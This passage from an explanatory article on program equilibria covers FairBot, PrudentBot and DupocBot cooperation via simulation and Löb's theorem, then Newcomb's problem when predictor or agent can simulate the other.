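If there is no shared sequence, each program uses its own random numbers and passes them on to the programs it simulates. Even with two players, this extension still supports equilibria that Oesterheld's original construction cannot. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double the amount and returns either $2 or $4. The longer record of simulated moves lets player 1 check that player 2 returns $4 about half the time, and there is an equilibrium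 in which player 1 always sends the money. The original program uses only one simulated move and cannot support any equilibrium in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 varies the amount returned.

The folk theorem also holds with only independent choices in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one from each player's action. In the three-player game, suppose player 2 defects with probability q. Each of the others sees a defection in its simulations with probability at least q(1 − ε). Player 2's gain is then at most 5q − 6q(1 − ε), which is negative if ε is below 1/6. Whether players 1 and 3 react on the same occasions doesn't matter, because each reaction lowers player 2's payoff by a fixed amount.

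In other games, a punishment works only if two players carry it out together. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 pieces of gold, each of whom can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- If fewer than two hire a lawyer and at least one pirate defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each (or the only defector gets 14), and everyone else gets nothing.
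- If one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the one who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Two pirates can hold the third to a payoff of 9 by hiring lawyers, so no threat point is above 9. Shared randomness therefore allows an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and gets 10.

Without it, pirate 1 can do better than by cooperating. It submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, depending on a random number that is the same in every simulation a given program runs. In pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects either in every round or in none, and the same is true in pirate 3's simulations. But the real programs have different random numbers, so pirate 1's actions in pirate 2's simulations, in pirate 3's simulations and in the real game are all independent.

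If the other two respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, there is a 9/16 chance that both do. When pirate 1 really defects, it gets 9 in those cases and 14 in the rest, averaging about 11.19. When it really cooperates, it averages about 9.44. Overall it averages 10.75, more than 10. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of the two responses works either.

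### A limit on all programs that only simulate

Other simulation-based programs can do better in some games. In another example, player 1 again receives $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and can keep everything or return $4. If player 2 submits a program that always returns $4, player 1 can simulate it any number of times, because that program runs no simulations.

If player 1 ran only one simulation, player 2 could gain by switching to a program that returns $4 with probability p. Player 1 would then send the money with probability p, and player 2 would average p(6 − 4p), which is $2.25 at p = 3/4, compared with $2 from always sharing. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 averages p²(6 − 4p), which is highest at p = 1. Sharing is then an equilibrium, although Cooper and colleagues' own algorithm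 cannot produce it without shared randomness.

However, no simulation-based program can get the three pirates to cooperate without a shared sequence. The proof requires that the programs halt against each other, and that no program threatens to run forever if another makes the wrong move. Define the depth of a run as the largest number of simulations nested inside one another. The depth depends on the program's random numbers, and a simulation always has a smaller depth than the run that contains it. The proof then shows that each pirate would have to look deeper than another:

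1. Let t be the largest number for which pirate 1's program reaches a depth of at least t with probability 3/4 or more. Suppose pirate 1 switches to a program that defects at those depths and otherwise behaves as before.
2. The other programs can see these defections only in runs with a depth of at least t + 1. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still averages at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers, and both must do so.
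3. Let a be the probability that pirate 1 defects and b the probability that pirate 2 sees it. Even if pirate 3 always sees it, pirate 1 gains 4 with probability a(1 − b) and loses 1 with probability b. To deter pirate 1, b must be at least 4a/(4a + 1). Since a is at least 3/4, b must be too.
4. So pirate 2's program must reach a depth of at least t + 1 with probability 3/4 or more. But then pirate 2 could defect at those depths, and by the same calculation pirate 1's program would have to reach a depth of at least t + 2 with probability 3/4 or more. This contradicts the choice of t.

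Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider had a similar problem, since each needed more steps than the other. Here, shared randomness removes the problem because a deviation and its punishment can depend on the same random numbers. Tennenholtz's programs don't need shared randomness because they detect any change by comparing program texts, so his folk theorem covers equilibria that simulation alone cannot reach. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without shared randomness.

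### Objections to random stopping

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises FairBot for its potentially long running time. Filan made a similar point to Oesterheld, since two FairBots with a small ε simulate each other for a long time before giving the answer they could have given immediately. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could recognise the pattern. It could draw the length of the chain of simulations at random and work out the final move without running any of them. For two FairBots, it doesn't need the length, because every chain ends in cooperation. This would save time against opponents the compiler recognises, and FairBot could still simulate the rest. Without such a shortcut, a strict time limit would again require a default for the runs that don't finish.

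Filan also objected that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives it 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Oesterheld replied that defecting may be less safe than it looks. An opponent could choose its program at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates and each later program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A player that defects against the first program gains 1 when it meets that program but loses 3 when it meets the second. If the opponent picks the first program with probability ε, the second with probability ε(1 − ε), and so on, defecting against the first is worthwhile only if 1 is greater than 3(1 − ε). This requires ε to be above 2/3, the same limit as for FairBot.

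But this reply depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30 percent of the programs in a tournament do nothing useful, and thought that an entrant should mostly try to exploit them. Three of the 21 entries in LessWrong's 2013 tournament always cooperated. FairBot could be given an extra instruction to defect against any program that never looks at its opponent's code, but Oesterheld considers such checks unsatisfying tricks. FairBot needs to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if FairBot defected. A player can test this in a repeated game by defecting once, but can't in a single game.

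A game theorist who saw Cooper and colleagues' work at a conference found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness remains an intuitive idea, although he can give concrete arguments for why some programs are more robust than others. It is unclear how severely a program should punish a small deviation. FairBot punishes mildly. With ε = 0.05, if its opponent cooperates 95 percent of the time instead of always, FairBot averages about 2.90 and the opponent about 2.91, so each loses only about 0.1. Oesterheld has shown that FairBot also cooperates with several programs that use proofs instead of simulation.

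Cooper and colleagues define precisely what counts as a simulation-based program. It may use the other players' programs only by running them, and it may run them only against the players' programs or other simulation-based programs. Without this last restriction, a program could run FairBot against a third program that cooperates only if FairBot's text contains some detail, such as an extra space. FairBot would usually copy the third program's move, which would reveal whether FairBot's text contained the space. The first program could then treat two opponents differently because of their spacing, even though it had only run them. The definition excludes this, but it does not specify how a program should respond to an opponent that behaves slightly differently than expected.

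## Programs that search for proofs about each other

Programs that stop at random still have to run their opponents. A program can instead predict its opponent by proving facts about the opponent's source code. For example, if the opponent counts to 10^50 and then cooperates, the program can use a short proof to predict the cooperation without running the count.

A program needs a formal proof system to find such arguments mechanically. A common choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. Any text can be encoded as a number, so sentences of PA can describe what a program does and whether a proof exists. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the simplest proof search, which checks every string of characters in alphabetical order.

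*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. (Oesterheld's later epsilon-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent instead.) If PA proves only true statements about these programs, no opponent can exploit the proof-based FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two of them meet, each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. It isn't obvious that such a proof exists, but Vladimir Slepnev showed in 2012 that it does, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

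### Löb's theorem

The theorem uses two similar expressions, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses the difference between them. "PA ⊢ φ" is our own statement, made from outside the system, that PA has a proof of the sentence φ. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic which states that some number encodes a proof of φ, so PA can use it in its own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

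In words, if PA can prove the statement "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ. For example, anyone who trusts PA will accept that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. But PA can prove this "if" statement only if it can prove the conjecture.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Kleene's recursion theorem produces a program that contains its own text:

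1. There is a sentence ψ for which PA proves that ψ is equivalent to (□ψ → φ).
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then (□ψ → φ) has one too, by step 1. PA can also check the proof of ψ, which gives a proof of □ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so PA ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
3. We assumed that PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), so PA ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ.
5. Since ψ now has a proof, PA ⊢ □ψ, and step 3 gives PA ⊢ φ.

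### Why two proof-based FairBots cooperate

Let A be the sentence "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and B the sentence "program 2 cooperates with program 1", where both programs are proof-based FairBots. Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows:

1. Program 2 cooperates if A has a proof, and program 1 cooperates if B has a proof. PA can verify this from the code, so PA ⊢ (□A → B) and PA ⊢ (□B → A).
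2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each, so PA ⊢ (□(A and B) → (□A and □B)).
3. Combining these, PA ⊢ (□(A and B) → (A and B)).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ (A and B).

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate. Each player gets 3, and a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1, because the other program then defects too. The same argument does not prove mutual defection, because these programs defect only when they fail to find a proof.

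The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. They can even use different proof systems, provided that both systems can prove everything some shared system can, that Löb's theorem applies to the shared system, and that the shared system can prove that the first condition holds.

Like the epsilon-grounded FairBot, this one cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Without this axiom, PrudentBot could not prove that a FairBot would defect against a constant defector. If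 PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the false one that the defector will cooperate, and FairBot would then cooperate. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot exclude this case. With the axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Limiting the length of proofs

The proof-based FairBot is not quite a program, because no procedure can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof. If the opponent defects, the search for a proof of its cooperation never ends. DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", solves this problem by limiting the search:

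1. Check every string of at most k characters to see if it proves that the opponent will cooperate with DupocBot(k).
2. If one does, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

This program always halts, but when two copies meet, cooperation seems to require an endless chain of proofs. The first copy needs a proof that the second will cooperate, which means proving that the second will find a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on. No proof of k characters can contain an endless chain, so it seems both searches must fail and both copies must defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens. All either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

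Critch used his bounded version of Löb's theorem to prove that the copies do cooperate when k is large enough. Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a sentence about the number k. In the form needed here, the theorem is that if the system proves (□_k p(k) → p(k)) for all k, then it proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The copies therefore cooperate for every k above the threshold.

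The proof avoids this chain because it uses only the rule that a short enough proof leads to cooperation, together with a self-referential sentence like the one in Löb's argument. It does not retrace either program's search. A single proof of fixed length N covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k takes about 2N characters, plus a constant and the digits of k. If N were 10,000 and k were one million, the total would be a little over 20,000 characters, well within the limit.

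### Conditions on the proof system and on k

Critch's theorem requires a proof system with these properties:

- It can represent every computable function, as PA can.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. The traditional notation of PA writes 5 as SSSSS0, so merely naming k would take more than k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a long number needs to appear only once.
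- It can verify its own proofs cheaply enough. If a sentence has a proof of length n, let E(n) be the length the system needs to prove that this proof exists. When n is a constant multiple of log k, E(n) must grow more slowly than k.

Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, but did not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker bound for a specific system, in which E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem because any power of log k eventually falls below k, though this may happen only when k is very large. Even ignoring constant factors, the 16th power of log k (to base 2) stays above k until k is about 3.5 × 10^32. The true threshold could be much lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound on E(n).

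Nobody has calculated the threshold for a standard system. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests first finding the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate when using a weak proof system.

The two programs also don't need the same limit. Critch proved that a wide range of programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each allows longer proofs for longer opponents. The allowance is necessary because a proof about a program has to identify that program. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of 7 times the square of the opponent's length is enough, which is 7 million characters for a 1,000-character opponent. Both limits must still be above some threshold.

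### Proof compared with simulation

Duclaux and colleagues point out that the record of a finished simulation proves what the program does on the input it was given. Any prediction obtained from a finished simulation therefore also has a proof, although the proof may be as long as the run.

A proof can also show things that no simulation could, such as what a program does after 10^50 steps, or that it cooperates with every possible opponent. Two programs that simulate each other need a time limit or random stopping to avoid running forever, but if they search for proofs instead, a single proof can establish what both will do.

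The drawback is the computation needed to find a proof. Oesterheld argued that mutual simulation takes less. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be more efficient than simulation if it starts with the hypotheses that would resolve the circular reasoning. Oesterheld is clearly right about the alphabetical search. Even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 10^6,020 strings of 20,000 characters, while two epsilon-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05 make 20 calls on average. A programmer who knows Löb's argument could avoid most of this search by having the program try that argument first, but this helps only when the argument applies to the opponent's code.

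Some programs are easy to run but hard to prove anything general about. A large neural network computes its output from billions of numbers set by training. Anyone with a copy can run it on a given input, and a record of the calculation proves what it outputs for that input. But the numbers don't provide readable rules from which to prove, for example, that the network will cooperate with every opponent that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues consider the gap between their small programs and such networks one of the main obstacles to applying their theory. They hope that methods for identifying what parts of a network do will help other programs reason about it.

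### Proof-based programs against epsilon-grounded ones

If one player submits a proof-based program and the other an epsilon-grounded FairBot, each has to predict an opponent that works by a different method. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that they can still cooperate. Let F be the sentence "the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot":

1. If F has a proof, the proof-based FairBot cooperates.
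2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does the epsilon-grounded one, because it either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent's move.
3. So PA ⊢ (□F → F), and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ F.

The proof-based FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the epsilon-grounded one does too. PA can handle the randomness because the proof only has to distinguish random bits that trigger immediate cooperation from those that do not.

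Oesterheld obtained the same result for CIMCIC, a program that Critch and colleagues introduced. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against an epsilon-grounded FairBot, this implication follows directly from the opponent's code, as in step 2, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

An epsilon-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a constant defector, so it fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. The epsilon-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε, so the two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, they cooperate when θ is 0.95. When θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and the epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates only 5 percent of the time.

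If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. However, the note mostly leaves out limits on proof length, which matter for PrudentBot.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot(k), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Against a program that always defects, CupodBot(10) cooperates because no proof fits in ten characters. CupodBot(10^9) can search proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, which is enough to find one and defect. Two CupodBots with large k defect against each other, by Löb's argument with cooperation and defection swapped.

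Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot(k) plays CupodBot(k). Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. Their proof system is PA with one symbol for cooperation, one for defection, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without stating which. The argument has four steps:

1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
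2. Exchanging cooperation and defection throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot's code, and vice versa.
3. So exchanging the moves in both programs reverses what each one does. But here this only makes the two programs trade places, so CupodBot must play the opposite of whatever DupocBot plays.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

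One difficulty is that the proofs refer to programs by number, and swapping the two symbols does not change an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built the symbols into the programs' names, so that swapping the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

DupocBot therefore gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0. CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect, but neither fact has a proof that fits within k characters, so both searches fail. A larger k doesn't help because it also changes both programs.

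### Outcomes that depend on the length of a proof

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean 4, a programming language whose core program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines. Its reliability doesn't depend on who wrote the proofs, but readers have to trust the definitions, and the researchers identify ten that matter. About 96,000 lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs efficiently enough for Löb's argument.

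The formalisation also corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They had stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against every program when k is large. Reasoning from proofs about one's own action can go wrong in this way because an implication with a false "if" part is true. A proof that DIMCID will defect therefore also establishes that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection, which leads DIMCID to defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

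Twelve programs form 78 possible pairs, counting each program against itself. The formalisation settles 69 of them for large k. The other nine depend on how long a proof that a search failed has to be. If DupocBot's opponent cooperates only because its own search found no proof within k characters, DupocBot has to prove that the search failed, also within k characters.

A proof that a search failed cannot always fit within that search's own length limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Like the diagonal program, it does the opposite of what it finds. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and make the proven statement false, so the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of this failure fitted within k characters, it would also prove that the program defects, so the search would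 have found it.

The nine pairs are connected to an open question in logic. For each number n, the system can prove that no proof of at most n characters leads to a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least n^c characters for some positive constant c, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. In each of the nine cases, showing that the required proof fits within k characters would show that about n characters are enough.

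One case is CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. PrudentBot has the same difficulty when both its searches have the limit k, because it must prove that its opponent's search for a proof fails against a constant defector.

| Programs, both with limit k | If the required proof fits | If it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
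| DupocBot and CupodTrollBot | Both cooperate | DupocBot defects, CupodTrollBot cooperates |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |

When proof searches are unlimited, PrudentBot avoids the problem by using the stronger system PA+1. So for PrudentBot, the cooperation that Barasz and colleagues, and Oesterheld, proved may not carry over to programs with equal limits on proof length.

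### Partial information about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that did not receive each other's exact code. Instead, each of eight programs received a probability for every program in the set, with higher probabilities for those most similar to its actual opponent. It cooperated if the programs it would have cooperated with had a total probability of at least α. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation here, because the programs it has proved cooperative can reach a total of α without including its actual opponent.

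The researchers measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. They looked for equilibria, and they also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. When similarity depended on behaviour and α was 0.8, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 for α = 0.5, while for α = 1 programs cooperated fully only if they could identify their opponents with certainty.

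These results assume that the proofs required in the unsettled cases exceed the limit. If the proofs fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that cooperation depends on some information about behaviour. If each player can change its program's move without changing what the other program receives, the only outcome in which neither player gains by switching programs is mutual defection, as in the original game.

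## Newcomb's problem when one side can simulate the other

In a program game, both players predict and choose, but in Newcomb's problem one player predicts and the other chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

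Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is right with probability R, the agent can expect R × $1,000,000 from taking only the closed box and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 from taking both. With R = 0.9, these amounts are $900,000 and $101,000, and taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever R is above 0.5005. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes gives $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

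These standard arguments leave out how the predictor works. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a causal reasoner should take one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent.

### The agent might be the simulated copy

Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, shows the copy the same two boxes, and fills the real closed box if the copy takes only the closed box. The copy has the agent's memories and sees what the agent will see, so neither can tell whether its choice will determine whether the predictor fills the real closed box or which boxes the agent takes home.

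Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to be either, and wants the original to receive as much as possible. If it is the original, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. If it is the copy, taking one box gains the original $1,000,000. The average gain from taking one box is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, without requiring the choice to influence the past. This holds whenever the probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001. For a nearly perfect predictor, evidential decision theory gives one-boxing an advantage of about $999,000, twice what causal decision theory gives when that probability is one half. The advantage is larger because evidential decision theory takes one agent's choice as evidence that the other will choose the same way.

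Several people found this argument independently. Scott Aaronson published it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis published it a month later. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says that he wrote a paper on the idea twenty years earlier and that the journal *Mind* rejected it. The philosopher David Lewis came close in 1979, when he described simulating a person as the ideal way to predict him, but he did not consider that the person might be the simulation.

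The argument assumes that the agent's choice gives it no evidence about whether it is the copy. In Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, which makes no such assumption, the agent does not know whether the predictor fills the box before the choice or waits to observe it. A causal reasoner that expects to take both boxes has reason to think the predictor is waiting, so it should take one. But if it expects to take one box, it should think the predictor has already acted, so it should take both.

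### How exact must the simulation be?

An agent could base its choice on almost anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an odd number of letters. Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably predict this one choice can predict everything else about the agent, and so must have a copy of it. He calls the problem "you-complete", after the computer science term "complete", which describes a problem whose solution would also solve every other problem in its class.

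A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the predictor only has to predict the choice between the boxes, which may depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the agent could make the choice depend on any memory or feeling it liked, but the agent may not actually do so. The same reader pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. The predictor could then fill the box without simulating anyone, and the person would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes.

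Quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state exactly, which is a physical obstacle to simulating a person perfectly. Neal thinks that measuring the coarser features of a brain might be enough to simulate a similar person, but that some people would still choose differently from their simulations. Digital computers, however, are designed so that their states are easy to copy. If the agent is a program in an artificial environment, a predictor with a faster computer can run a perfect copy of it.

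Errors that are equally likely for everyone do not weaken the argument. In his 2006 paper, Neal gives the example of a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box after an accurate simulation. An error that occurs whenever the agent thinks of a particular argument is more serious, because an agent that has thought of that argument has reason to consider itself less predictable than others.

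An agent that could tell whether it was the copy or the original would do even better. It would take one box as the copy and both boxes as the original, and the original would receive $1,001,000. An exact simulation prevents this by giving both runs the same input.

### Does the copy choose, and does it care?

Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects this can reason, "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation," and Neal accepts that such a person should take both boxes. Consciousness matters less if the agent is a deterministic program, since the simulated run and the real run then give the same output. A programmer can compare the totals, which are $1,000,000 if the program outputs "one box" and $1,000 if it outputs "both".

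The copy must also care what the original receives. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, so the copy cannot spend the money. If the copy cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to it, and the agent should reason as if it were the original. Causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes again.

Neal considers it bizarre for the copy to be indifferent to the original, because their thoughts are almost identical and the copy cannot rule out being the original. He also compares the original to a person's future self, who is not quite the same as the present one either. This comparison gives the copy a reason to care about the original, but its uncertainty alone does not, since an agent can be unsure who it is and still want money only for itself. The premise that the copy cares is much safer if the agent's goal is not about itself,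 such as giving the money to charity.

The predictor might run three copies and follow the majority. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies then has a 3/4 chance of being a copy. Neal calculates that the original does best if all four take one box with probability about 0.99983, which yields an average of eight cents more than $1,000,000. The average is higher because the original occasionally takes the extra $1,000, while it is very rare for two of the three copies to take both boxes in the same run. Treating the copies and the original as a single agent that must always act alike can therefore miss the best policy, though the gain here is tiny.

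### When the predictor only sometimes simulates

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. The predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box with probability one half, without simulating the agent. An agent that commits to taking one box expects $750,000, and an agent that commits to taking both expects $251,000.

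The probability that the agent is the copy is now disputed. Heads leaves only the original, while tails produces a copy as well. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the copy and the original, so the copy gets 1/4. "Thirders" treat the three possible positions as equally likely, so the copy gets 1/3. With the usual amounts, both should take one box, because the expected gain from doing so, calculated causally, is $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder.

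The disagreement matters if the closed box can contain only $2,500. Committing to one box is then worth $1,875 on average, and committing to both is worth $1,625. A thirder calculates that taking one box rather than both gains 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167, and so takes one. A halfer calculates 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000, a loss of $125, and so takes both. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown that, when all the dependence comes from exact copies, the best policy to commit to in advance is always compatible with causal reasoning and thirding.

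### What remains if the predictor never runs the agent

A predictor can be fairly accurate without simulating anyone. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families, with different churches, diets and favourite books. The predictor uses records of how similar residents chose to forecast new choices with 80 percent accuracy. Evidential decision theory still recommends taking only one box. But Neal recommends taking both, because no copy of the agent exists and so a causal reasoner cannot be the copy.

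Aaronson's blog post avoids this conclusion by defining anything that can predict a person's future behaviour as an instance of that person. But this definition doesn't establish whether the predictor contains anyone who is choosing. For example, the formula for the sum from 1 to n predicts the output of a program that adds the numbers one by one, without repeating those additions. Krumm and Müller's unproved conjecture about step-by-step prediction would support Aaronson's view, but it allows exceptions.

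Cooper and colleagues suggest another reason for an agent to identify with a prediction. If behavior is what matters, an agent could treat anything that is sure to match its choice as a copy of itself. They also show that simulations can approximate many other kinds of dependence. For example, we could model Neal's predictor as simulating the agent 60 percent of the time and otherwise guessing at random, which makes it right 80 percent of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). All their methods require the prediction to vary continuously with the agent's probability of taking one box, so the methods don't cover a predictor that fills the box for an agent certain to take one box but leaves it empty for an agent that is 99.9 percent certain.

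With this model, a causal reasoner in Neal's town would take one box, but the resident would have to give a substantial probability to being something in the predictor's records. Those records contain only other people's choices, and the model reproduces the predictor's accuracy without giving the resident any reason to believe they are part of the records. Without an actual simulation, the better argument for taking one box is about policies. If a programmer writes an agent before the predictor reads its code, the programmer can cause the predictor to fill the box by making the agent take only one box. This argument doesn't require a copy or a conscious program, but it applies to the programmer's choice of code and doesn't obviously apply to the program's later choice of boxes.

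### The agent simulates the predictor

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev published Gary Drescher's problem "Agent simulates predictor" in a post called *Example decision theory problem*. The problem reverses the first case, because the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can run the predictor to the end. The predictor cannot run the agent, so it has to reason about the agent's code.

Suppose the predictor may use 1,000 steps and the agent may use 1,000,000. The agent works as follows:

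1. Run the predictor to find out how much money it put in the closed box. Call this amount X.
2. Work out the payoffs, which are X for one box and X + $1,000 for both.
3. Choose the option with the larger payoff.

The agent will take both boxes whatever amount X is in the closed box. The predictor can establish this without running the agent, because X + $1,000 is larger than X for every X. The proof takes a few lines, however long the agent's simulation of the predictor takes. So the predictor leaves the closed box empty. The agent runs the predictor, learns that X is 0, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A program whose only instruction is "take one box" would have got $1,000,000.

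The agent makes no mistake in its calculation, and the forecast is correct. Unlike Scriven's avoider, the agent isn't trying to make the forecast false. Information can't normally harm someone who is free to ignore it, but here the predictor responds to how the agent will use the information. The extra computing power does no harm by itself, because a program could run the predictor to the end, disregard the result, and take one box. If the predictor could prove this from the code, that program would also get $1,000,000.

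An agent that has run the predictor is in the same position as one that can see into the closed box. Neal says that most supporters of both causal and evidential decision theory would then take both boxes. An evidential reasoner that runs the predictor therefore ends up with $1,000 too, although it would have taken one box had it not known the forecast.

### Choosing a policy before looking

One remedy is for the agent to choose a policy before it runs the predictor. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible forecast. There are four policies, which correspond to the four ways a program can react to a forecast of its output.

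| Policy | Payoff if the box is full | Payoff if the box is empty | Forecast that would be correct | Payoff with a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Both | $1,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | Neither | None possible |

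Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more in each of the two middle columns where the policies differ only in that choice. But if the predictor is competent, always taking one box earns $999,000 more than always taking both.

The third policy does what the predictor expects, so its payoff depends on what the predictor tries to prove. Suppose the predictor fills the $1,000,000 box only if it proves that the agent will take just that box. If it found such a proof, it would fill the box, and the agent would then take only that box. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists and the predictor finds it if the predictor's limit on proof length is large enough. The agent gets $1,000,000. But if the predictor fills the box unless it proves that the agent will take both, the same reasoning yields a proof that the agent will take both, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that always takes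 one box gets $1,000,000 from both predictors.

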